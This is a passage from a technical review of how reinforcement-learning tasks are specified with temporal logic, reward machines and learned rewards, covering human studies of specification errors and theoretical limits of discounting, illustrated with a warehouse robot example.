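The more elaborate successors have brought limited gains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods with equal training budgets. REvolve did best in three of the four task suites, but the others differed little consistently. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped. Additional rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights. A person reviewing the code therefore faces the same problem as the practitioners who tuned Lunar Lander's weights.

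### Generated reward machines

A generated reward machine at least separates the stages of a task from the reward values. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the reward machines, the labelling code and a plain-language instruction for each state. A second model criticised each draft, though a person could do this instead. Agents trained this way solved several long grid-world tasks on which the other methods made no progress. A Minecraft-like task, in which the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before mining a diamond, needed no human correction.

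People stepped in for the following tasks:

- Unlock a door and pick up an object. The machine did not account for the agent dropping the key. A person asked for a transition back to the earlier state, with a reward of −0.1 to cancel the 0.1 for picking up the key. The agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly dropping it and picking it up.
- Find a key in a corridor of rooms. The machine gave too few intermediate rewards, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
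- Move objects with a robot arm. The agent learned to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. A person changed the sizes of the rewards but not the events that triggered them.

Only the first correction changed how the machine recorded progress. The other two changed how it guided learning, and a reader checking the machine against the instruction would have had no reason to make them.

Parac and colleagues tested a newer model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, on twelve instructions such as "Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order." In 114 of 120 attempts, the generated machine gave the same results as an expert's on every possible trace. The other six machines were malformed, which a program can detect. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 attempts succeeded. These results are much better than those for industrial requirements, but the instructions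 are short and state the order explicitly. Parac and colleagues trained their policies on the expert-written machines, so their training results do not test the generated ones.

### Inferring a specification from examples

Sometimes showing a task is easier than describing it. The manager could drive the robot through a few round trips and have a program find a formula that accepts them. Unfortunately, many formulas do, ranging from "true", which accepts every run, to a formula that lists the demonstrated runs one by one and accepts no others.

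A common approach is to choose the shortest formula that fits the examples. In the table below, a formula's length is the number of propositions and operators it contains, and each row adds one example to those above it. A dash marks a step with no label.

| New example | Shortest formula that fits all examples so far | A bad run it still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Good: dock, –, shelf, –, dock | true | The robot never leaves the dock |
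| Bad: dock, –, –, –, dock | F shelf | The robot stays at the shelf |
| Bad: dock, –, shelf, –, – | (F dock) U shelf | dock, shelf, – |

The last formula is one symbol shorter than the intended one, F(shelf ∧ F dock), and classifies all three examples the same way. It requires that at every step before the robot reaches the shelf, the robot is at the dock or will be there later. If the shelf is one step away, starting at the dock satisfies this requirement, so the robot never has to return. The formula is strange, and a reader could easily mistake it for one that requires the round trip.

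None of the examples enters the zone, so the search can fit them all with a formula that leaves it out. A program with only good examples also needs another way to reject "true", which every run satisfies. It can assume that the demonstrator was following a rule, and favour formulas that few random runs would satisfy. Suppose it halves a formula's weight for each extra symbol and, for each demonstration, divides the weight by the share of random runs that satisfy the formula. The full warehouse formula has nine symbols and "true" has one, so the full formula starts with 1/2⁸, or 1/256, of the weight of "true". If one random run in 100 satisfies the full formula, two demonstrations multiply its weight by 10,000, which puts it well ahead of "true".

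The safety clause takes much longer to learn. Adding "∧ G ¬zone" lengthens the formula by four symbols, which divides its weight by 16. If 90% of random round trips avoid the zone, each demonstration multiplies the weight by only 1/0.9, so the formula with the clause outweighs the formula without it only after 27 demonstrations. Demonstrations provide little evidence for rules that an untrained robot would rarely break, even if breaking one could injure someone.

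A language model can supply some of the missing information. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe L\*LM, a method that combines expert demonstrations with L\*, a classic algorithm for learning automata. L\* learns from answers to questions about whether particular sequences of events are acceptable, and the language model provides those answers. The manager could answer the same questions, perhaps more reliably.

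Programs that learn reward machines from an agent's own trajectories can learn from bad runs as well as good ones, which is an advantage, because each trajectory comes with a reward or a judgement of success. The coffee-delivery agent described earlier learned its automaton this way, and Prob-IRM searches for a small machine for much the same reason that other programs look for short formulas. But these methods recover the hidden structure of a task that someone can already score, so they are less help to a manager who can't score runs.

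### Learning a reward from comparisons

Another option is to dispense with the formula. A person watches pairs of runs and picks the better one each time, and a neural network learns a reward that predicts those choices. A standard model sets the probability that the person prefers run A to run B at

1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the total reward the network gives a run. If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual choices more probable.

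This requires no propositions or operators, so it can capture preferences that are hard to define, such as wanting a robot to move naturally. Such preferences also vary more between people. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' judgments had a correlation of 0.83 on whether a task was complete, but only 0.54 on naturalness.

The result is a large set of network weights that no one can read as a statement of the task. Creus Castanyer and colleagues make this objection to Motif, a system that trains a reward model on a language model's preferences between runs. If none of the manager's pairs includes a robot in the forbidden zone, the comparisons contain no information about how to score one. A reader could spot the same gap in a formula because "zone" would not appear in it, but to find it in the network, the manager would have to think of testing a run through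 the zone.

### Judging a formula someone else wrote

An inspectable draft is useful only if the person reviewing it can tell whether it is correct. Newcomb and Ochoa found that, given five attempts, four of the six models produced at least one correct formula for 14 of the 15 requirements, but someone who knows temporal logic may have to pick out the correct one. The models also explained each formula in plain language, which helped with the difficult ones, but a model that has misread a requirement may repeat the mistake in its explanation. People in Siu and colleagues' study had the same kind of task as someone reviewing a generated formula, and they were wrong about formal specifications more often than not.

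This judgement is still needed even when there are later checks. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot planner that generates its behaviour from a translated LTL formula. Its guarantee of correctness depends on the translation and on what the formula's words refer to, so a plan that satisfies the wrong formula still counts as correct.

Drafting also lets people approve a formula without noticing choices they would have had to make if they had written it themselves. An engineer who writes the navigation requirement by hand, for example, has to choose between "output" and "F output", and so has to ask whether a delay is acceptable.

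## Checking that the specification says what was meant

Someone who approves a formula is predicting which behaviour it allows. Several experiments have measured how often such predictions are wrong. People do poorly with logical formulas, and so do experts who design rewards.

### Approving a specification

The capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues is the most direct test. The team recruited 62 adults, of whom 13 rated themselves familiar with formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic. Each case showed a small grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes red opponents who never moved, together with an STL specification that limited blue's plans. Blue had to avoid red, reach the flag and bring it home. Participants chose one of three answers:

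- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because some plan meets it and still loses.

Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a pool of 60, and rated their confidence each time. A specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants had practised beforehand with feedback, and they earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

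They got an average of 13.6 out of 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50% on average.

Participants also made dangerous errors. They usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. The warehouse manager would make the same mistake by picturing one good round trip, seeing that the formula accepts it, and approving the formula.

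The format, length and nesting of the specification made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat (its correlation with the score was 0.28), but the 13 familiar participants were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Across all participants, confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers, so it is of almost no use to a colleague deciding which approvals to double-check.

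Researchers have generally assumed that people can read these specifications. Siu and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers claiming that formal specifications are interpretable. Three cited social-science research in support, but none used that research in its method, and none tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

### Asking people to show their work

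Siu and colleagues ran a follow-up study, led by Isabelle Hurley, that tried to get people to explore a specification before judging it (*Still Tricky Logic*, 2024). The 55 participants each saw ten specifications for an agent that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. This time, participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

Two of the three groups had to draw example trajectories before answering. They needed three that met the specification and won to support an answer of "valid", or one that met it and lost to support "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked whether each trajectory met the specification.

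| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw trajectories, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw trajectories, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. After the team excluded people who gave up, each group had only about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a gain of ten points. Drawing trajectories may help a little, but it took nearly twice as long, and participants still got about a third of the answers wrong. The scores look better than in the first experiment mainly because participants chose between two answers, so guessing alone gives 50%.

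Without feedback, 34% of the trajectories people drew did not meet the specification they were meant to illustrate. But when a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn trajectories that met it. They had understood the rules well enough to draw some permitted runs, but missed that the rules also permitted a losing one. One participant took the more promising approach of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it.

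### What trained people get wrong in LTL

Judging a whole task combines several skills, which *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested separately on people who already knew some LTL. The project began after two of the team heard a robot-planning talk that introduced LTL with a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The test questions used short sentences about three coloured lights or a toy locomotive, so the subject matter added almost no difficulty.

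| Group | Wrong when explaining a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 later students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Greenman and colleagues sorted the mistakes into types. The table below gives the main ones with examples from the warehouse. The counts combine all three groups, which together gave 427 explanations and 398 formulas. One answer could contain several mistakes.

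| Mistake | Warehouse example | In explanations | In formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out "always", or assuming it is there | Writing ¬zone for "never enter the zone", which checks only the first step | 22 | 64 |
| Assuming a restriction that the formula lacks | Writing F dock for "reach the dock and stay there" | 7 | 42 |
| Applying a condition at the wrong step | Reading G(shelf → scan) as a scan one step after the shelf | 24 | 17 |
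| Forgetting that "until" requires its ending | Thinking that a run with no delivery can satisfy ¬zone U delivered | 34 | 2 |
| Thinking that "until" forbids overlap | Reading loaded U dock as a ban on being loaded at the dock | 21 | 0 |

The experts who wrote the disputed reference formula for the GPS navigation requirement may also have forgotten that "until" requires its ending.

Specialists also make mistakes. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues put questions about LTL and LTLf to 24 people at or connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics. These specialists got 34% of their formulas wrong, compared with 21% to 25% for students who had recently had lectures on the subject and about two-thirds for beginners on another course, who were asked only about LTL. The specialists had no refresher, and many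 answered within 15 minutes, so the comparison with the students is a little unfair to them.

Participants in the same survey also judged whether a formula accepts a particular run. The specialists were wrong 8% of the time, compared with 20% when describing a formula in words. The recently taught students were wrong 2% to 3% of the time, compared with 16%. The runs were short, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reviewers should spend their time on individual runs.

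### Experts designing rewards

Most reward designers validate a specification by training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting the numbers, rather than by reading the specification. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed the teams behind published driving systems, and all eight that replied had chosen their rewards by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers it studied closely gave the full reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so readers of the other nine could not have checked the task.

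Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience each spend an hour designing a reward function. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and thirst returned with a 10% chance at each step. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger (hungry or not) and thirst (thirsty or not).

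A reward of 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise states this task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added something to it. The team then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were correct when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had therefore submitted a reward that did not encode the task.

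One of the faulty rewards was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible, with being fed and not thirsty best and being hungry and thirsty worst. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step without ever eating, while one that walks to distant food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing 1 per step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants set rewards this way, by judging how good each state is. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards over time.

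Watching the trained agent did not reliably correct these mistakes. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. With the DDQN algorithm, one participant's abandoned reward scored about 138,000 and the submitted one scored about 1,000. Designers who tune a reward by watching one learner may fit it to that learner's settings more than to the task.

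### Is logic easier to get right than reward?

Error rates were lower for logic than for rewards, but the tasks were different. Researchers and specialists wrote wrong formulas 28% to 34% of the time, while 53% of the reward designers got their task wrong. Each formula had to express only one sentence about lights or a locomotive, whereas each reward had to produce the right behaviour in twelve layouts. The reward designers were also trying to make learning fast, which tempted them to change the task. When Siu and colleagues asked about whole tasks specified in logic, most answers were wrong.

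LTL cannot express the food-and-water task, in which the agent should be fed for as many steps as possible. None of these studies gave comparable groups of people the same task in both languages, so they don't show which is easier to get right. A fair test could use the warehouse round trip, which both a formula and a reward with memory can express, and count the bad runs that each version allows.

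Mistakes in a logical formula are easier to demonstrate than mistakes in a reward function, though. A single unwanted run that satisfies the formula proves it wrong, and a program can search for such a run. To prove a reward function wrong, someone has to show that unwanted behaviour scores higher than the intended behaviour, which depends on the environment and the discount factor. This is a good reason to prefer a formula for tasks that can be expressed as one, even if people find it no easier to read.

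### Were the tests too hard?

These experiments were arguably a hard test of formal specifications. In both STL studies, people had to consider every possible plan in a game they had just learned, after a short introduction to the notation. Most had no training in logic, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them. An engineer who reviews the same kind of robot every week may do much better, and Siu and colleagues do not apply their percentages directly to real robot validation. They also cite earlier work on the formal language Z, in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did.

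Wording can also matter. In one version of LTL, the operator for "at the next step" was called "after", and some students took it in its everyday sense. Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state" for a later group and found some evidence that this helped. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest showing a formula as a timeline. Siu and colleagues suggest displaying example runs next to the formula, or asking people which of several specifications is right, because people shown only one are biased towards approving it. They also wonder whether auditors and lawyers, whose work involves looking for loopholes, would do better than logicians.

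Training users for longer is another option. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a free online tutor in which each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception. When a user picks a wrong answer, the tutor shows a run that satisfies either the chosen formula or the correct one, but not both. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and had got 23% of them wrong, most often by assuming or omitting "always". These figures do not show whether the users improved.

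The experiments weaken this objection but don't eliminate it. Presenting specifications in English removed the symbols but did not raise accuracy, and familiarity with formal methods raised confidence more than it raised scores. The specifications in the first STL study contained at most 49 symbols, which is short for a working robot. Better displays and training may well help, but anyone who relies on them should first measure how often their own reviewers approve a bad specification.

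### A validation procedure for the warehouse

People judge a single run much more accurately than they explain or write a formula. It is therefore reasonable to show runs to the manager and leave the formula to a program. The steps below combine ideas from these studies but have not yet been tested on real users. They use the formula F(shelf ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬zone.

Before seeing any formula, the manager sorts a set of runs into acceptable and unacceptable. The set should include ordinary successes, obvious failures and near misses, such as a robot that stops a metre short of the dock. A program then checks whether the formula sorts the runs the same way. This works only if the manager's answers are sound. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which scores a reward by how well it agrees with a person's preferences, warns that the score can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect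 what the person believes. Having the manager judge a few runs again a week later is worthwhile, because a changed answer may mean that the manager has not yet decided what the task is.

The next step is to search for a run that passes but is unwanted. The manager can try to imagine a malicious robot, but the follow-up study suggests that people often miss such runs, so a program should search too. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a suitable method. The program keeps every formula up to a chosen size that fits the labelled runs and picks one as its current guess. It then finds a run that satisfies only one of two formulas, the guess or a rival, and asks the user to accept or reject that run. Each answer eliminates one of the two, and often many other formulas.

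In tests on 36 target formulas, the program found every target when it compared all rival formulas. It needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond the ten starting runs to search up to 5.1 million candidates. Another program simulated the user in these tests and never mislabelled a run. Because the method discards every formula that contradicts an answer, one labelling mistake by a human user would eliminate the correct formula.

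In the warehouse example, a program can produce rivals by introducing mistakes that people typically make. The first three rivals below follow the tutor's rules for generating wrong answers. The fourth adds a requirement that the robot stay at the dock. As before, a dash marks a step with no label.

| Rival formula | Run that separates it from the original | Original | Rival | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
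| F(shelf ∧ F dock) ∧ ¬zone | dock, –, shelf, zone, dock | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| F(shelf ∧ dock) ∧ G ¬zone | dock, –, shelf, –, dock | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| F shelf ∧ F dock ∧ G ¬zone | dock, –, shelf, –, – | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| F(shelf ∧ F G dock) ∧ G ¬zone | dock, –, shelf, –, dock, – | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The manager agrees with the original on the first three runs. On the fourth, the robot returns to the dock and drives off again, and the manager prefers the rival. The new formula can be shortened to

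F shelf ∧ F G dock ∧ G ¬zone,

because the robot's final stay at the dock comes after everything else anyway. The first question also settles the safety rule at once, much faster than good demonstrations alone could.

With STL, the program can also look for runs that barely satisfy the formula, as Siu and colleagues suggest. The earlier STL formula requires only that the robot's distance from the zone stay above zero, so it accepts a run in which the robot comes within one centimetre of the line. A manager who sees that run will probably ask for a wider margin.

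The program then tests for vacuous clauses, which are clauses that can be removed without changing any verdict. It deletes one clause at a time and searches for a run on which the full and shortened formulas give different verdicts. Without F shelf, the formula accepts a robot that never leaves the dock. Without F G dock, it accepts one that stops at the shelf, and without G ¬zone, it accepts the shortcut. So none of the three clauses is vacuous when any sequence of labels is possible.

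The program should then repeat the search using only runs that are possible on the actual floor. If a fence closes off the zone, no possible run can break the safety clause. That is harmless if the fence is real, but the search would give the same result if someone had left the zone out of the simulator or if the zone's detector never fired. The program should also confirm that at least one possible run passes. If the only route to the shelf crosses the zone, the robot cannot satisfy the formula.

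Conditional rules need an extra check. Suppose the manager adds G(worker → stopped), meaning that the robot must be stationary whenever a worker is in the aisle. Every log without a worker satisfies this rule, so even a thousand such logs are no evidence that the robot stops for workers. The engineer has to count the logs that contain a worker, and stage some runs with one if there are none.

None of these searches can reveal a problem that involves something missing from the formula. For example, a program that combines "shelf", "dock" and "zone" will never produce a run in which the robot knocks over a rack. The last step is therefore to list what the specification omits by checking the robot's sensor list and past incident reports, and by asking the people who work on the floor.

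| Unmentioned | A run the new formula accepts | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The trip takes nine hours | Add a deadline |
| The load | The robot returns without the box | Require the box at the dock |
| Racks outside the zone | The robot knocks one over on the way | Add "never hit a rack" |
| People outside the zone | The robot passes a worker at full speed | Add a speed limit near people |
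| Battery | The robot arrives almost empty | Leave it free, since it charges at the dock |

A single clause forbidding all other changes would be simpler, but the robot could not satisfy it, because even a perfect trip drains the battery and moves a box. Someone has to decide which side effects matter. Decisions to leave something unconstrained also belong in the record, because someone reading the formula later cannot otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

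## Turning the specification into a training signal

The manager and the engineer have agreed on the formula F shelf ∧ F G dock ∧ G ¬zone, but a standard learning algorithm cannot train on it directly. The algorithm needs a Markov reward after every step, whereas the formula is only true or false of a whole run. According to Jothimurugan and colleagues, most methods translate the specification into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, attach rewards to the combined system's transitions, and then run an off-the-shelf algorithm on the result.

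### The product of environment and automaton

Researchers call the combination a product. Each of its states is a pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the automaton's. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′, the labelling function L reads s′, and the automaton moves to δᵤ(u, L(s′)). The probability of reaching the pair (s′, u′) is therefore

P(s, a, s′) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

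With the handwritten machine for the simple round trip, a successful run goes through these pairs:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | dock | aisle | shelf | aisle | dock |
| Machine state | Outbound | Outbound | Returning | Returning | Done |

The machine's state serves the same purpose as the flag in the earlier corridor example. The aisle at step 1 and the aisle at step 3 are now different states, so the task is Markov again.

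The learner does not have the probabilities P but can use the product without them. A program can take a step in the simulator, label the new state and look up the machine's next state. The robot still needs the machine and the labelling function after training, because its policy takes the machine's state as an input.

The simplest reward is 1 when the machine first reaches an accepting state and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, a successful run earns 1 and a failed run earns 0, so a policy's expected return is its probability of success. Most algorithms discount, however, and that can change which policy is best.

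### What discounting does to "eventually"

In the four-state example from the beginning, the gamble succeeds half the time, while waiting has probability ε of succeeding at each step and so always succeeds eventually. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, waiting had the higher return. With ε = 0.001 and the same γ, the gamble still returns about 49.5, but waiting returns only about 8.9. These returns assume a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. Giving the reward only on arrival multiplies both returns by 1 − γ, so their order stays the same.

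By the formulas given earlier for the two returns, waiting has the higher one when

εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)) > γ / (2(1 − γ)).

Cancelling γ and 1 − γ, which are both positive, and multiplying out gives

2εγ > 1 − γ + γε, so γ(1 + ε) > 1, so γ > 1 / (1 + ε).

| ε | Average wait in steps | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.9901 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9990 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

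The learner has no access to ε, so it cannot check whether its γ is high enough. For any γ the designer picks, some ε is small enough to make the gamble look better.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for "eventually goal" under all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. Suppose such a reward existed, and consider an environment where action 1 always reaches the goal and action 2 leads to a state the agent can never leave. Action 1 must then have a higher expected return than action 2 by some margin. Now change the environment so that action 1 very rarely fails, while the state behind action 2 leads to the goal with a tiny probability per step. Action 2 is now the better choice because it eventually reaches the goal with certainty. But discounting makes a run's return depend almost entirely on its early steps, and over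 those steps both actions look almost the same as before, so action 1 still has the higher expected return.

Averaging the reward over an endless run avoids this problem for "eventually goal" and "never enter the zone", but not for tasks such as "return to the dock infinitely often". A robot that returns less and less often still satisfies that formula, but its average reward falls. The same work shows that no single reward machine with averaged rewards handles this formula in every environment. It leaves open whether a designer who knows the environment's states and actions, but not its probabilities, could always build a suitable one.

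### Why no number of samples is enough

Designers want a guarantee that an algorithm will find a good policy after a known number of samples. The standard one is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance and an acceptable failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose score is within the tolerance of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on these choices and on the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

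PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that PAC algorithms exist for an LTL formula only if it has a fixed horizon H, meaning that the first H steps of any run settle whether the run satisfies the formula. "Eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the zone" have no such horizon, because the agent could reach the goal or enter the zone for the first time after any number of steps.

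The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, an agent is in a room with two buttons. In the first environment, button 1 opens the way to the goal with probability p, and button 2 opens a trapdoor with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent can press again. The second environment swaps the buttons. An agent that keeps pressing the correct button reaches the goal with probability 1, while one that only presses the wrong button never reaches it.

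The probability that nothing happens in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. An agent that has seen nothing can only guess, and in at least one of the two environments its guess is wrong at least half the time. The failure probability there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping it below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No fixed number of presses is enough for every value of p.

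Yang and colleagues extend this to every LTL formula without a fixed horizon. For each formula, they find an endless run and a detour that, taken at any point, would change whether the run satisfies the formula. For "never enter the zone", the run stays at the dock forever and the detour goes through the zone. They label the two environments so that staying in the room continues the run and one exit takes the detour, which makes learning to satisfy the formula as hard as finding the right button.

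They also tested existing LTL learning algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. With enough samples, the algorithms almost always found a near-optimal policy, but the number they needed rose steeply as p fell. An engineer who doesn't know p can't tell whether training has gone on long enough.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If only the first H steps count, the agent can receive a reward of 1 after step H if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, without discounting. Very rare events also no longer matter. In the two-button problem, even the best policy reaches the goal within H steps with probability at most Hp. If Hp is below the tolerance, either button is good enough. If Hp is above it, p is large enough for the agent to discover which button is right.

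Adding a deadline changes the task, though. In the four-state example with ε = 0.001, waiting succeeds within 200 steps only about 18% of the time, so the gamble is the better policy. Waiting becomes better once the deadline is at least 694 steps.

### Repairs and what each one assumes

In the warehouse formula, F G dock requires the robot to eventually stay at the dock forever. No finite log can confirm this, so there is no point at which to reward the agent for success. The limit-deterministic Büchi automata mentioned earlier address this by giving the agent an extra action, which declares that the robot will stay at the dock from then on. The automaton then enters an accepting state and remains there while the robot is at the dock. If the robot leaves, the run fails. The agent earns a reward for each step in an accepting state. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy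 for this reward is also the best for the formula, but how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities.

Voloshin and colleagues proposed eventual discounting in 2023. It applies the discount only when the run visits an accepting state, so the number of steps between visits doesn't affect the score. In the four-state example, waiting then scores 1/(1 − γ) and the gamble scores half that, so waiting correctly ranks above the gamble for any γ.

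The discounting problem can return for tasks that must recur forever. Suppose one robot keeps returning to the dock but has a 5% chance of breaking down permanently after each visit. It will eventually break down, so its probability of satisfying "return forever" is 0. A second robot fails at the start half the time and otherwise keeps returning forever. At γ = 0.9, the first robot scores 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, and the second scores 5. The second scores higher only if γ exceeds 1/1.05, which is the same condition as before with the breakdown probability in place of ε.

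Discounted versions of LTL change the meaning of the formula instead. "Eventually goal" now counts for less the later the agent arrives, and the gamble in the four-state example becomes the correct answer. Discounting makes learning tractable because it limits how much the distant future can matter. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a horizon beyond which nothing can change a run's score by more than that tolerance. They show that discounted reward machines, one reward based on limit-deterministic automata and an early discounted form of LTL all meet this condition. At γ = 0.99, everything after step 459 accounts for less than 1% of the maximum return. At γ = 0.999, that point comes at step 4,603, so raising γ to stay closer to the formula's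 original meaning also requires the agent to learn over a much longer horizon.

The table shows how each repair handles the four-state example with ε = 0.001.

| Repair | Result in the example | What the designer has to know or accept |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Ranks waiting first if the deadline is at least 694 steps | Success after the deadline does not count |
| Reward from a limit-deterministic automaton | Ranks waiting first if γ exceeds about 0.9990 | The right γ depends on unknown probabilities |
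| Eventual discounting | Ranks waiting first at any γ | Recurring tasks still need a high enough γ, and the agent has no reason to hurry |
| Discounted LTL | At γ = 0.99, scores the gamble 0.495 and waiting 0.089 | Early success counts for more than late success |
| Lower bound on every non-zero transition probability | With a bound of 0.001, the designer can choose a safe γ and sample size | Someone has to know the bound |
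| Best-effort learning | Returns a policy and a limit on how far it falls short of the best | The limit can be 1, which says nothing about the policy |

Researchers have also obtained guarantees from other facts about the environment, such as how long it takes to settle into a steady pattern. Engineers can read these facts from a simulator's code, but they rarely know the smallest failure probability of a real robot.

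A deadline is probably the best choice for the warehouse. The manager already needs one to rule out the nine-hour trip, and can judge "within 20 minutes" much more easily than γ = 0.9990. With a deadline, F G dock means that the robot must be at the dock at the final step.

### Rewarding progress

If the reward is given only at the deadline, an untrained robot will almost never receive it. Using STL's robustness value as the reward can give the robot more guidance, because a near miss scores higher than a run in which it never leaves the dock. But maximising average robustness is different from maximising the probability of success. Suppose one policy always passes with a margin of 0.1 metres, while another passes by 2 metres 60% of the time and fails by 0.5 metres otherwise. Their average robustness values are 0.1 and 1.0, so a learner will choose the second policy, even though it fails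 40% of the time.

The compiler for SPECTRL, the small specification language described earlier, combines margins with credit for completed stages. Jothimurugan and colleagues score an unfinished run as

α + 2C(d − D) + B.

Here α measures how close the run came to the next stage, and C is an upper limit on the absolute value of α. The run has completed d of D stages, and B is a lower limit on the score of any finished run. In the round-trip example, D = 2, C = 12, B = 0, and α is 0.5 minus the distance to the next stop in metres. A robot that stops 3 metres short of the shelf scores −2.5 − 48 = −50.5. One that reaches the shelf but gets no closer than 10 metres to the dock on its way back scores −9.5 − 24 = −33.5. Finishing another stage always counts for at least as much as any difference in distance.

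This shaping never reverses the order of two runs whose original scores differed, so the best policy stays the best if every action has a predictable result. In a random environment, the learner averages scores over runs, so the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order, and the best policy may change.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks for a simulated robot with noisy movement. Success approached 100% in every training run on five of the tasks and in four out of five runs on the two longest. Without the shaping, the algorithm learned only if it happened to try a policy that finished the task. A method that used plain robustness as its reward did about as well on some short tasks but poorly on the longer ones, partly because its policy had no memory of which stops it had already made.

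Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), from Toro Icarte and colleagues, gets more out of each step without changing the reward. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the return of each action in each state. QRM keeps a separate set of estimates Qᵤ for every machine state u. After moving from s to s′, the agent uses the machine to work out what that move would have earned in every machine state, and adjusts each estimate Qᵤ(s, a) towards

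rᵤ + γ max Qᵤ′(s′, a′),

where rᵤ is the reward the machine would have given, u′ is the state it would have moved to, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose the robot wanders back to the dock before it has ever reached the shelf. In "Outbound" the move earns nothing, but in "Returning" it would have completed the task and earned 1. The robot can therefore learn how to get home before its first successful outward trip. It can do this only because the machine's rules are available for the program to read.

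### Learning one subtask at a time

Rewarding progress can also lead an agent into a dead end. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a warehouse in which a robot must visit either corner C₁ or corner C₂ and then go to B, without touching any obstacles. There is no direct way from C₂ to B. A typical reward gives similar credit for both corners, so a robot that learns the way to C₂ first may never find B.

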